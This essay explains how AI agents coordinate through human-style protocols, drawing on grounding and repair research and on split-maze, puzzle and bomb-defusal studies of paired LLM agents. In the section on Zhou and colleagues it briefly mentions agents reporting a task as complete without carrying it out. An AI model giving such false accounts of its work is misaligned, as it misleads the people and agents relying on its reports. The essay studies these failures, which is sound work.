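# How AI agents coordinate and misunderstand each other through communication protocols made for people

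## What communication protocols do for people, and why AI agents use them

A communication protocol is a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. People have devised many for use among themselves, such as the phrases of air traffic control, the layout of a military order and the steps of peer review. Developers now apply the same rules to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and takes a series of actions, including sending messages, to reach a goal. Agents hold meetings, report up a chain of command, read instructions back and review one another's papers. Whether the rules work for agents depends on what they do for people, and a short radio exchange shows most of what they do.

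A controller tells a pilot to descend and maintain 4000 feet. The pilot repeats the instruction, a step known as a readback, but says 3000. The controller replies, "Negative, I say again," the correction that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority prescribes in *SERA.14075 Exchange of communications*, and repeats 4000. The pilot reads back 4000. In the version a controller tells in AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, the controller misses the wrong number, and the pilot descends into conflict with another aircraft already at 3000 feet.

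Rules govern every part of this. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Radio and Interphone Communications* instructs controllers to make a first call by giving the aircraft's identification, their own unit, the message, and the word "over" if needed. The CAA's *SERA.14045 Transmitting technique* defines "over" as "My transmission is ended, and I expect a response from you", so the word gives the other party the turn and obliges them to reply. A pilot who reads back a clearance must include the aircraft's call sign, and the controller must check that each item is right. The controller has the authority to issue the clearance and is responsible for a wrong readback that goes uncaught ("That's on me," writes a controller at AVweb). On the lines between controllers, emergency messages take priority over clearances, and clearances over progress reports.

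Even in this restricted vocabulary, "negative" can mean "no," "permission not granted," "that is not correct," or "not capable," and the pilot has to tell from the situation which one applies.

### Common ground and grounding

People do much the same thing off the radio, where no rules require it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. He stumbles over the last word, she says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Although he had already spoken the question, he had not succeeded in asking it until she was ready to answer.

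Clark and Brennan use the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know that they share. Grounding is the process of adding to it. They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, then the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. People can't understand each other perfectly, so they aim for a grounding criterion, which they meet when both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

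Speakers need positive evidence that they have been understood, because if they only watched for signs of trouble, they would take silence for understanding and often be wrong. So listeners nod, say "uh huh", keep their eyes on the speaker, or continue with a fitting remark. But an "uh huh" is itself an utterance, and if every utterance needed another to accept it, no conversation could get past its first utterance. Clark and Brennan answer that some evidence needs no separate acceptance. A fitting reply shows that the listener understood the question and also moves the conversation forward.

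How much evidence people want depends on what they are trying to do. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number word for word more than 70 percent of the time. In another recording, a speaker gives an address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the listener repeats "forty-one", the speaker says "nine", and the listener corrects it to forty-nine. The altitude exchange follows the same pattern, but here no regulator requires the listener to repeat anything. People tend to repeat things back when exact words matter, and radio procedure makes this compulsory so that it happens even when nobody feels doubtful.

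The medium also affects how people communicate. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium can have, including whether the parties can see each other, whether a message arrives the moment its author produces it, and whether the reader can go back over it. Face-to-face talk has six of these. Email has the other two, which let the reader review a message and the writer revise it before sending. Asking for a correction by email is slow and takes more effort, so it is better for writers to get the message right before they send it.

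### Turn-taking and repair

People in conversation also need a way to settle who speaks next. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, the founders of conversation analysis, used tape recordings to describe the rules that people appear to follow. The rules apply at each point where a turn could end. If the current speaker has picked someone, that person has the right and the duty to speak. Otherwise, whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue, and the rules apply again at the next possible ending. In one recording, Sara picks the next speaker by offering something to Ben, who answers, and after a pause to Bill, who says no. The order of the rules matters because two people could be entitled to the same turn if a speaker's choice and a volunteer's claim ranked equally.

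In a debate, the order and length of turns are set beforehand. This is tidier, but in ordinary conversation a listener who missed something can say so right after the turn that caused the trouble.

People then repair the conversation. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), use "repair" for every way of dealing with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, whether or not anyone has made a mistake. Speakers do most of it themselves. For example, a woman says that a man is going to make his own paintings, then changes it to "his own frames". Listeners usually point to the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it. In one recording a student says that on certain days she is home by one ten. "One ten?" asks her friend. "Two o'clock," she replies; her class ends at one ten. The friend may not have known there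 was an error, but the question was enough for the student to find it.

People often ask each other to repeat or clarify what they just said. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports 2053 such requests in 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The same basic forms appeared in all 12 languages: an open "huh?", a narrower "who?", and a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "she had a boy?". People tend to choose the most specific form they can, which saves the other person effort. Open requests like "huh?" become much more likely when there is noise or when the listener is busy with something else. On average, the request and answer together take no longer than the remark they clarify.

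### What an agent has when it reads a message

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an AI agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions, often to achieve a set goal. They focus on agents that combine a large language model with software for using tools, passing messages and keeping a memory. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means it produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person, without implying a human-like process underneath. The same caution applies to saying that an agent "understands".

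A model draws on what it learned in training and on its context window, a limited stretch of text that holds its instructions, the messages so far and the results of its actions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) treats the window as the agent's short-term memory. In its example, a user falsely tells a model that Costin Bădică is the new chief executive of Google, and the model writes the welcome email. The prompt doesn't affect the answer when the next user asks who runs Google, because it changed nothing in the model. Developers add longer-lasting stores, but whatever an agent retrieves from them has to come back into the window before the model can use it.

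In Clark and Brennan's terms, an agent with a new message is roughly like someone reading a letter. It can reread the text while it stays in the context window, but it cannot see its partner's face. Two copies of one model share a large background from training, which seems to give them some common ground, but neither has the other's instructions or recent observations unless someone puts them in a message. Reid and colleagues list wrong assumptions about what another agent knows among the main ways groups of agents fail.

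Repairing misunderstandings is also harder for agents. When a fixed script decides which agent goes next, as in a debate, an agent may have no turn in which to ask a clarifying question such as "one ten?" unless the designer included one. Between people, a fitting reply is excellent evidence of understanding. Language models are trained to produce fitting replies, so a fitting reply from an agent is weaker evidence that it understood. This is one reason agents make different partners from people in safety-critical work.

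### Should agents use human language at all?

The simplest reason AI agents use human communication protocols is that language models learned from text people wrote. That text includes many orders, minutes and referee reports, so a developer can ask for one without defining the format from scratch. Agents also join organisations that already use these formats. Reid and colleagues describe businesses automating one department at a time, so that an agent handling new hires has to coordinate with the agents that set up computer accounts and payroll. In a partly automated firm, it will have to coordinate with people too. People can also read the record afterwards to find out who told whom what.

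Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, think this a poor bargain. Inside a language model, information takes the form of long lists of numbers that vary continuously. Call the sending agent's internal state *h*. To send a message, the agent has to turn *h* into words, and the conversion is many-to-one: different states can come out as the same sentence. The receiver works back from the sentence to an estimate, *ĥ*, which will almost never equal *h*. Zhou and colleagues take the squared distance between the two, average it over the agents and add it up over all rounds of the exchange:

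*L* = Σₜ E‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖²

They argue that this total cannot fall to zero while agents talk in ordinary language, and that better prompts or added memory will not solve the problem. In practice, they warn, one agent may misread its task and base its report on that misreading, and a second agent that cannot observe the environment may then plan from the report. They would rather have models trained from the start to work together, with explicit roles, exchanging structured messages that carry internal states directly.

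The loss is real, but the formula counts as error everything in the sender's state that the receiver fails to recover, whereas the grounding criterion requires only that the receiver understand enough for the current purpose. A pilot needs the number 4000, not the controller's state of mind, and a sentence can carry that number without loss. The formula also adds up the losses from each round without accounting for correction, although readback and repair exist to stop small losses from turning into large ones.

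Some of the evidence that Zhou and colleagues cite also points to problems other than the message format. They describe agents that report a task as complete without having carried it out, but such a report would be just as false if it were written as a list of numbers. Many of their other examples come from early systems such as AutoGPT, which ran on much weaker models than today's. Their worry about vague goals still holds. Two agents told to "optimize efficiency", their example, can pursue different things while appearing to agree. Experimenters can measure how much these problems hurt performance in practice by splitting a task's information between two agents and comparing their score with that of one agent that has all of it.

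Agents could also use a language that is stricter than conversation but still readable. Before language models, designers of multi-agent systems used formal languages such as KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and ACL (Agent Communication Language), in which each type of message had a defined meaning, conditions for its use and an expected effect. The radio term "over" works in much the same way. If agents exchanged internal states instead, they would leave no readable record, and Zhou and colleagues concede that ordinary language has "irreplaceable advantages" for people who have to inspect and debug these systems. They leave open how to keep ordinary language for inspection and debugging while agents communicate with each other through another channel.

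### Delivery and meaning

The rules described so far, from the readback rule to the relevant next turn, are human protocols, which people made for exchanging messages with one another. Engineers also use the word "protocol" for machine protocols, which fix how software packages and delivers a message. Two examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a standard for passing messages between agents. Zhou and colleagues point out that the content of these messages is still mostly human language.

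In Higgins's *How protocols turn agentic AI into a game of telephone* (2025), Petros Efstathopoulos, vice president of research at the cybersecurity company RSAC, said that some people expect agent communication protocols to guarantee the information they carry. The protocols only provide the connection. He said that when agents pass work from one to the next, errors accumulate and sometimes grow, and people blame the protocol because it made the chain possible.

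Clark and Brennan distinguish four states that a listener can be in: unaware that anyone spoke, aware of it without having caught the words, sure of the words, and sure of what the speaker meant. A machine protocol can deliver the words "optimize efficiency" intact, but the receiving agent may still take them to mean something the sender never intended. Getting from the words to the meaning takes grounding, which doesn't ensure that the message is true. Efstathopoulos makes a comparison with a telephone call in which someone quotes the wrong price for Amazon stock. Nobody expects the phone company to correct the price. The listener can read it back perfectly and still believe the wrong price until somebody looks it up.

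## Pairs of AI agents that each hold half the information

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, measured how much misunderstanding hurts two agents' performance by giving each of them half of a maze. Psychologists had already used mazes to study how people talk to each other. People can describe the same maze in many equally correct ways, so partners have to settle on one.

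### The split maze

Each maze is a grid of six rows and six columns with a start, a goal and walls in about 30 percent of the cells. The shortest route usually takes seven to nine steps. The experimenters make two copies and hide about half the cells in each, so that only the two copies together show the whole maze. Each copy goes to one of two agents, which run on the same language model and can write to each other however they like. The agents must agree on each move and can make only one at a time. The conversation ends when they announce the end with a set phrase, or after 50 turns. The prompt also includes an instruction to hurry because the game is timed. This may discourage checking, though a model working alone gets the same instruction.

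Afterwards another model, GPT-4.1, extracts the route from the transcript, and a program tests it against the real maze under many ways of numbering rows and columns. A pair can therefore use an odd notation without penalty as long as both agents use the same one. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the pair's last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, the score is

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

which gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for getting no nearer to it.

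Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models. Each also worked alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps, and did 100 runs per setting. With the full map, half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all of them did worse in pairs than alone, and the paired scores vary widely:

| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Mean score | Mazes finished |
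|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

GPT-4.1 mini can solve these mazes alone, but two copies working together finished about one in a hundred. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one, seem to lose the most from working in pairs. The grading is a little unfair to two models in the table. GPT-5's few failures came from a notation that the grading program did not recognise. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, and the program marked this as a failure even though the rules don't forbid it.

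### Two ways to count rows

The opening messages partly explain the spread. OpenAI's o3 first states that row 0, column 0 is the top left, then lists its half of the map cell by cell and asks for the cells it lacks. GPT-4.1 mini says it can move right and asks what its partner sees.

Two copies of Grok 3 shared positions without stating which coordinate came first. One gave row then column, and the other read column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mismatch. The first agent abandoned a correct reading of its own map and apologised for it. The pair then ruled out an open cell and favoured a move into a wall.

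The same thing happens in a smaller maze, invented here to show every step. The agents are named North and South. North numbers the rows from 0 at the top, South numbers them from 1 at the bottom, and both letter the columns from the left. The N or S after each cell marks whose map shows it.

| North's row | South's row | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | start | wall (N) | open (S) | open (S) |
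| 1 | 3 | open (N) | wall (S) | open (N) | open (S) |
| 2 | 2 | open (S) | open (N) | wall (S) | open (N) |
| 3 | 1 | wall (N) | open (S) | open (N) | goal |

The only route goes down two cells, right one, down one and right two, which makes six moves. North's map shows an open cell below the start, so North proposes moving down and South agrees. To find out what lies to the right, North then asks whether row 1, column b is open. The cell North means is a wall, but South checks its own row 1, which is the bottom row, finds column b open and answers yes. North proposes moving right into that cell. South agrees because it has just confirmed the cell is open, and they walk into the wall. They made one good move and stopped five steps from the goal, for a score of (6 − 5)/6, or about 0.17.

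Each agent read its map correctly, but South's row number is always 4 minus North's, so the two numberings agree only on row 2. If North had asked about row 2, column a, which is the right next move, South would have looked at the correct cell, and the agents would have appeared to number the rows the same way. North could have prevented the error by saying at the start that row 0 was the top row. South could still have caught it at the end, because its own map shows a wall directly to the right of where they were standing.

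### When a stronger model goes first

Which agent writes the opening message also matters. Davidson and colleagues paired o3 with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, and the pair scored 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 partly copied its style. It still proposed coordinates, but it no longer laid out the whole map and planned only a step or two at a time.

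A strong agent usually did not bring a pair up to its own level, even though it could veto any bad move. Grok 3 mini, however, kept scores high with several partners, apparently because it challenged mistakes. In one exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly reported a wall and suggested going back. Grok 3 mini replied that the map Gemini had shared showed an open path there, and Gemini admitted that it had misread its own map. The odds of any disagreement were about 0.6 times as high for two copies of the same model as for mixed pairs, so copies may also have fewer chances to catch such errors.

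The researchers then tried what they call relay inference. In one version, o3 worked with a weak model for the first two, four, six or eight turns, and then a second copy of the weak model replaced o3. A single opening message from o3 was enough to raise the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite substantially. o3 had seen only half the maze by then, so it can't have given them the solution, but it had fixed the coordinates and the frame of reference. In the other version, two weak agents started and o3 took over from one of them. This helped less the longer the weak agents had been talking.

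To check the link between grounding and success, the researchers had two models label about 2,600 transcripts. Pairs that agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them early tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69 across 53 pairings. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for those that went one step at a time, but planning ahead didn't help pairs that had not grounded anything. These are correlations, and stronger models do more of all these things. The relay is better evidence because the experimenters changed the opening themselves.

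### The collaboration tax

Mazes are one kind of problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the method to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, with 50 runs per setting. They chose puzzles that one agent should be able to solve alone, that neither half of the information settles, and that a program can mark on a scale from 0 to 1. Each puzzle also allows several equally valid notations, so that the two agents can't simply paste their halves together. The loss, which they call the collaboration tax, is

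tax = *s*(solo) − *s*(pair)

where *s*(solo) is the average score of one agent with the full information and *s*(pair) is the average score of two copies with half each. Since models differ in how well they do alone, the study also gives the loss as a share of the solo score:

ratio = (*s*(solo) − *s*(pair)) / *s*(solo)

Suppose model X scores 0.90 alone and 0.63 as a pair. Its tax is the drop in score, 0.27, and its ratio is 0.27/0.90, or 30 percent. If model Y scores 0.60 alone and 0.33 as a pair, its tax is also 0.27, but its ratio is 0.27/0.60, or 45 percent.

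Because a pair in effect goes over its answer several times, the solo agent gets one chance to revise its own. Across all models and tasks, pairs scored on average 28 percent lower than the solo agent. The table gives the averages for the three task families, along with a control in which one agent receives both halves.

| Task family | One agent, full information | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each | Average ratio |
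|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (routes, mazes) | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational (family trees, networks) | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint (schedules, seating plans) | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

When working in pairs, all 11 models lost the most performance on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks. One reason may be that a single wrong step ruins the rest of a route, while a mistake about one cousin in a family tree doesn't affect the other questions. The spatial tasks were also harder for one agent than intended, so the comparison between task types is imperfect. On constraint tasks, two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents did slightly better than one, as did two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents.

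The weakest models lost about half their solo score, and Sun and colleagues report that the loss falls steadily as capability rises. However, their chart orders the models by average loss, which partly explains the steady fall. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that capability did not predict the result across eight models. In its experiment, ten copies of a model held different pieces of information, could share them for free and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible score, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. When the software answered every request for information automatically, o3 rose to 95 percent. When the software made the requests and left the agents to answer them, o3 reached only 15 percent. It could do the work, but it did not send others what they asked for. The same model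 grounds its mazes carefully, so doing well in a two-agent puzzle doesn't guarantee helpfulness in a larger group.

Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano with three stronger models. The mixed pairs scored between 0.71 and 0.76, much closer to the scores of two copies of the stronger model (0.80 to 0.93) than to the score of two copies of GPT-4.1 nano (0.35). Having the stronger agent go first didn't help, unlike in the maze study. The order made no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost none with DeepSeek, while the pair with GPT-5 did somewhat better when GPT-4.1 nano went first.

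### Four places where the conversation fails

To find out what goes wrong, Sun and colleagues had a model describe 700 failed conversations in its own words. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and grouped these under four stages from Clark and Brennan's account of grounding. Another model then checked every conversation for each stage, and four human experts labelled a sample of 100. Agreement was moderate to substantial, both among the experts and between the model and their majority view.

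**Ungrounded claims.** A claim is ungrounded if neither agent's view contains what it states. In one street-map puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent its partner a list of walls with rows and columns swapped, so that a wall at (3,1) became a wall at (1,3). The partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the misplaced walls ended up in the agreed route. An invented fact is hard to recover from because everything the agents do afterwards depends on it. Nearly all successful conversations contained no ungrounded claims.

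Two copies of GPT-4o mini, each with six clues to a logic puzzle, took turns announcing a clue and drawing a conclusion. In seven turns, neither asked the other for a particular fact, and they got one of twelve answers right. In a simpler test from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent has an error code and the other has the manual that explains it. Google's small Gemma model left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, so the agent with the manual couldn't know which entry to send.

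Two agents that each hold half the information can act without ever combining it. In a maze conversation between two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one proposed a first move to the right, the other repeated it, and two messages later they declared the maze finished, though neither had written down the two half-maps together. Agents also need to share facts, not just conclusions. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If each reports only its estimate that they match, both say 50 percent, and neither learns anything about whether the order was correct. In the full version of this test, combining the estimates gave 44 right answers out of 60, while forwarding the facts gave 60.

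**Answers accepted without recomputation.** Another DeepSeek pair did combine its maps, and the merged map showed a wall at (3,4). Just below the map, the agent that wrote it proposed a route through (3,4), described that cell as open and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to check the route. South skipped the same check in the invented maze.

Two-thirds of the failed conversations showed at least two of these four failures, and a failure to combine views never occurred by itself. About 13 percent showed none, so the list is incomplete.

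Longer conversations don't necessarily help agents fix these problems. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PingEval*, gave pairs a fixed allowance of text and split it over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Scores mostly stayed flat or fell as the number of turns grew, even though more turns should never hurt, since the agents can always spread one long message over several short ones. In a task where one agent describes a photograph and the other picks it out, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average. People doing a similar task by voice did better than the models, succeeding 86 to 91 percent of the time with about 60 words per photograph, though they had more photographs to choose from and no limit on how much they said.

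### Predicting the loss and recovering some of it

If these habits cause the loss, it should be possible to estimate the loss from features of the conversation. Sun and colleagues fitted a statistical model to features such as message length, how often agents agree or disagree, and how much of its own half each agent discloses. On new kinds of task, the model explained just under half of the variation in the ratio (R² = 0.475) and ranked cases well. It also transferred to mixed pairs (R² = 0.41). But its inputs included the language model and task family for each case, and these had some of the largest weights. For a language model not in its training data, it predicted which tasks would go worse but not how large the loss would be. The study's abstract therefore goes too far in calling the loss "mechanically predictable from conversation features".

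A more direct test is to change the habits. The researchers added four instructions to the prompt:

- Give a source for every number, and leave unsourced ones out of the final answer.
- In your second message, ask your partner for one specific fact.
- Before proposing an answer, write out the combined facts from both views.
- Do not finish until the other agent has shown its own recomputation.

Together these recovered 38 percent of the loss, plus or minus 14 points. They recovered 27 percent on spatial tasks, 41 percent on relational tasks and 53 percent on constraint tasks, though the last two figures are very uncertain. The average gain in score was 0.079 in the study's main results but 0.037 in an appendix that compares 31 tasks, so the gain may be smaller than the main figure. The average conversation fell from 18.2 turns to 15.9, while the amount of text rose by more than 40 percent.

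The researchers also removed one instruction at a time. Without the recomputation rule, the recovery fell from 38 percent to 10 percent. Without the rule on combining views, it fell only to 36 percent, even though failing to combine views was the best single predictor of the loss. Perhaps an agent that has to recompute an answer ends up combining the views anyway.

Retraining is another option. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that after training, agents shared more of their private information and shared it earlier. They ignored their partners in 22.8 percent of cases, down from 26.3 percent. One measure of withholding stayed about the same, at 18.5 percent before training and 18.7 percent after.

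### Is it a reasoning failure?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from how agents talk and "not a reasoning deficit". Their main evidence is the control in the table above, where one agent that reads both halves loses only 0.026 to 0.049 compared with having the full information. Two agents lose another 0.103 to 0.273, so by this measure coordination accounts for 80 to 86 percent of the loss. They also argue that a prompt could not have recovered so much if the models had reached the limit of their reasoning.

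The control, in which a single agent reads both halves directly, rules out the explanation that the puzzles are too hard once the information comes in pieces. But an agent in a pair also has to work out what its partner lacks, interpret the partner's description and keep track of the position over many turns, all of which takes reasoning. The argument from the prompt is weaker still, because the instruction that mattered most was to recompute the answer, and a prompt can get a model to do reasoning it would otherwise have skipped.

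Other experiments suggest that an agent's reasoning after it receives a message matters. Chu and Shen sent an agent a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, along with the entry to look up. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With the same message and eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25. In one MT-PingEval task, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from extra turns only when it could not reason privately before writing. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which covers 1,620 experiments, calls agents "competent communicators but poor distributed reasoners" because they actively exchange information but then fail to put it together.

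By contrast, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested a newer small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on the split maze. It solved more than 85 percent of mazes when it had the full map, but pairs that could send each other unrestricted messages solved almost none. The study used different rules, with a fixed number of rounds and one predicted move at a time, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Pairs did better when they exchanged only probabilities for the next move, which a separate program had first corrected for bias.

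Sun and colleagues claim more than the evidence supports. The models can solve the puzzles, and most of the drop in performance appears only when two agents have to talk. But those conversations may still fail because of poor reasoning, and more reasoning at the right moment, especially before accepting an answer, seems to help.

Most of the models in both studies are now out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer flagship models than GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 series. Alibaba has followed Qwen3 with Qwen3.5, which Chu and Shen used. The newest model in either study is probably DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5 lost almost nothing on six-by-six mazes and did well on ten-by-ten grids, so today's best models may well lose little on puzzles of this size. The small, cheap models that businesses are likely to run in large numbers can still lose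 more, as the GPT-5.4 nano result shows.

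## Three AI agents that must agree on a code

The agents in the maze could write each other anything in English and still confused their rows. In the *Sanzaru* benchmark (Li, An and Du, 2026), three agents have to defuse a bomb, and not all of them can use ordinary language. Deaf sees the bomb but hears nothing. Mute holds the manual but can send only hand signs. Blind can cut the wires but can't see them. The names refer only to what the software lets each agent send and receive. The puzzles come from BOMBANANA!, a game for three people released on the games platform Steam on 2 September 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Blind, deaf and mute*.

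### One bomb, message by message

| Agent | Has | Can send | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | Sight of the bomb | Speech, hand signs | Mute and Blind hear the speech; Mute sees the signs |
| Mute | The manual | Hand signs | Deaf sees them; Blind gets one blank per sign |
| Blind | The cutters | Speech, hand signs | Mute hears the speech; Deaf and Mute see the signs |

In one of the simplest puzzles, the light on the bomb is green, and wires 1, 2 and 3 are yellow, green and red. Deaf says "Light is green", and Mute and Blind both hear it. Blind tells Mute "I feel three wires", which is true but doesn't help. Mute looks up green in the manual and finds that the team must cut the red wire. But Mute can't say "red" and doesn't know which wire is red. It can communicate only with a set of 42 hand emoji, and the game's rules don't give them meanings.

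The most common solution is to assign one sign to each wire. In its opening report, Deaf can list the wire colours and announce that one raised finger means wire 1, two mean wire 2 and three mean wire 3. Mute then answers with three fingers. Deaf says "Cut wire 3", and Blind, who received only a blank in place of Mute's sign, cuts it. Without the announcement, Deaf has to guess what the sign means. In the cartoon that opens the paper, Mute means wire 3, Deaf takes the sign for a yes, and the bomb goes off.

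The speaking order, which the simulator draws once and keeps for the whole game, also affects how early the cut can come. A message reaches agents later in the order in the same round and agents earlier in the order in the next round. The cut can come in round 2 if the order is Deaf, Mute, Blind, but only from round 3 if it is Mute, Blind, Deaf, because Deaf's instruction then arrives after Blind has taken its turn in round 2.

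A single wrong cut or running out of rounds ends the game. The limit is between 8 and 24 rounds, depending on the puzzle. Agents can see which round they are in but not the limit, so they don't know whether one more question will use up their last round.

### Scores for teams and for one agent alone

The benchmark has 120 puzzles, with five versions of each of 24 variants in seven families. Li and colleagues tested seven models, and each team consisted of three copies of one model. Each model played three versions of every variant, or 72 puzzles, three times each, for 216 games per model and 1,512 in all.

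The teams won 49 percent of their games. Gemini-3.8-Flash won 86 percent, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash (63), GPT-5.6-Terra (55), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (49), GPT-5.6-Luna (41), Claude Sonnet 5 (29) and Qwen-3.8-Flash (20). The ranking is a poor guide to which models cooperate best because, to save money, Li and colleagues left out the most capable models and switched off hidden reasoning, or "thinking", in DeepSeek, Claude and Qwen. In a separate run with unlimited thinking, Qwen won 60 percent of its games, enough for third place. With thinking limited to 4,096 tokens, it won only 31 percent, as fewer teams ran out of time but teams made more wrong moves.

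Li and colleagues also gave a single copy of GPT-5.6-Luna the view of the bomb, the manual and the cutters. It won 90 percent of the games, while the team of three won 41 percent. In the table below, the Luna columns cover the 16 variants that change one thing at a time, and the average covers all 24.

| Family | What is difficult about it | Average of seven models | Luna, team of three | Luna, alone |
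|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The light tells the team which wire to cut | 65% | 74% | 96% |
| Carving | The clue is a mark that has no name | 45% | 44% | 100% |
| Flashing Light | The light changes every round | 26% | 28% | 100% |
| Flashback | The light flashes a sequence once, and agents see only the last three rounds | 29% | 44% | 44% |
| Shuffle Wires | The wires change places after each correct cut | 71% | 83% | 100% |
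| Haystack | Most parts are irrelevant and fatal to touch | 45% | 39% | 100% |
| Bait | A button or sign on the bomb contradicts the manual | 65% | 33% | 100% |

By the measure used for pairs, the collaboration tax here is 49 points, more than half of the solo score. Only part of it comes from having to invent a code. A solo agent sees the light and cuts in the same turn, while a team's answer may be a round or more out of date when it reaches Blind. On the harder Flashing Light puzzles, Luna's team won no games and the solo agent won them all. The benchmark has no version in which all three agents can simply talk, so its results can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the delay.

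Li and colleagues offer a hint that a team has to agree on a code only once. The seven models averaged 79 percent on the simplest Base puzzle, which needs one cut. If every cut carried the same risk, they would average 0.79⁵, or 31 percent, on a puzzle with five cuts. They averaged 52 percent, which Li and colleagues attribute to teams reusing their code after the first cut. But some of the difference comes from averaging, because two of the models never lost the one-cut puzzle. Raising each model's own rate to the fifth power before averaging gives a prediction of about 43 percent. That leaves a smaller gain for reuse to explain, although the five-cut puzzle is also harder in other ways.

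Li and colleagues tested no people, so it is hard to say how good 49 percent is. The closest comparison is *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), which tested a similar game for two players. One player sees the bomb, the other has the manual, and they exchange ordinary messages. None of the five models defused any of ten bombs in real time, but nine out of ten pairs of people defused at least one. The people spoke aloud, whereas the models typed and had extended reasoning switched off. Even when the clock stopped while the models were writing, only two of them defused a bomb, one each.

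### How the teams lost

Li and colleagues had three copies of a language model, Opus 5, separately read the transcripts of all 771 lost games and label the one mistake that lost each game. The copies chose the same label in 616 games. A fourth copy decided the other 155, and a person reviewed nearly all of those decisions. The high agreement shows that the model applied the labelling rules consistently, but copies of one model can share a misreading, and nobody checked the games on which they agreed.

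| Stage | Share of losses | How teams lost |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | About 60% | They had no shared code; they read a code differently; they sent a fact to the wrong teammate; their protocol was too slow (18 games) |
| Reasoning | About 25% | Mute named the wrong wire; the answer was right for an earlier round |
| Execution | 14% | An agent with a correct instruction kept asking for confirmation (83 games); an agent acted before there was an answer (26 games) |

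A protocol can be too slow even when every message gets through. One GPT-5.6-Terra team had one sign for yes and another for no. Deaf asked about one wire per round, and Mute accepted or rejected it. Blind made correct cuts in rounds 8 and 13, but the bomb needed three cuts, and the game ended after round 16. In another game, Deaf described the bomb to Blind in the first round but never to Mute, who needed the colour to use the manual. Mute learned it from Blind only in round 8, the last round.

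The models lost for different reasons. Communication failures caused about three-quarters of the losses of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen, mostly because their teams never agreed on a code. Gemini lost only 30 games, and about 60 percent of those losses came from reasoning errors. GLM and Claude rarely acted too early, but they often hesitated. Hesitation was also three times as common as usual in the Bait family, where a sign on the bomb may read "DO NOT CUT" even though the manual requires the cut. Teams won 49 percent of the games with that sign, compared with more than 70 percent when the bait was an invitation to push a fatal button.

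The labels also cover errors of perspective, where an agent is wrong about what a teammate perceives, knows or can do. One game can contain several errors, and each counts even if the team recovered from it.

| Error | What the agent does | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed meaning | Acts on a guess at what a sign means, or passes the guess on as fact | 74% |
| Missing ability | Relies on something the teammate can't do, such as Blind seeing a colour | 67% |
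| Missing fact | Leaves out the teammate who needs the information | 54% |
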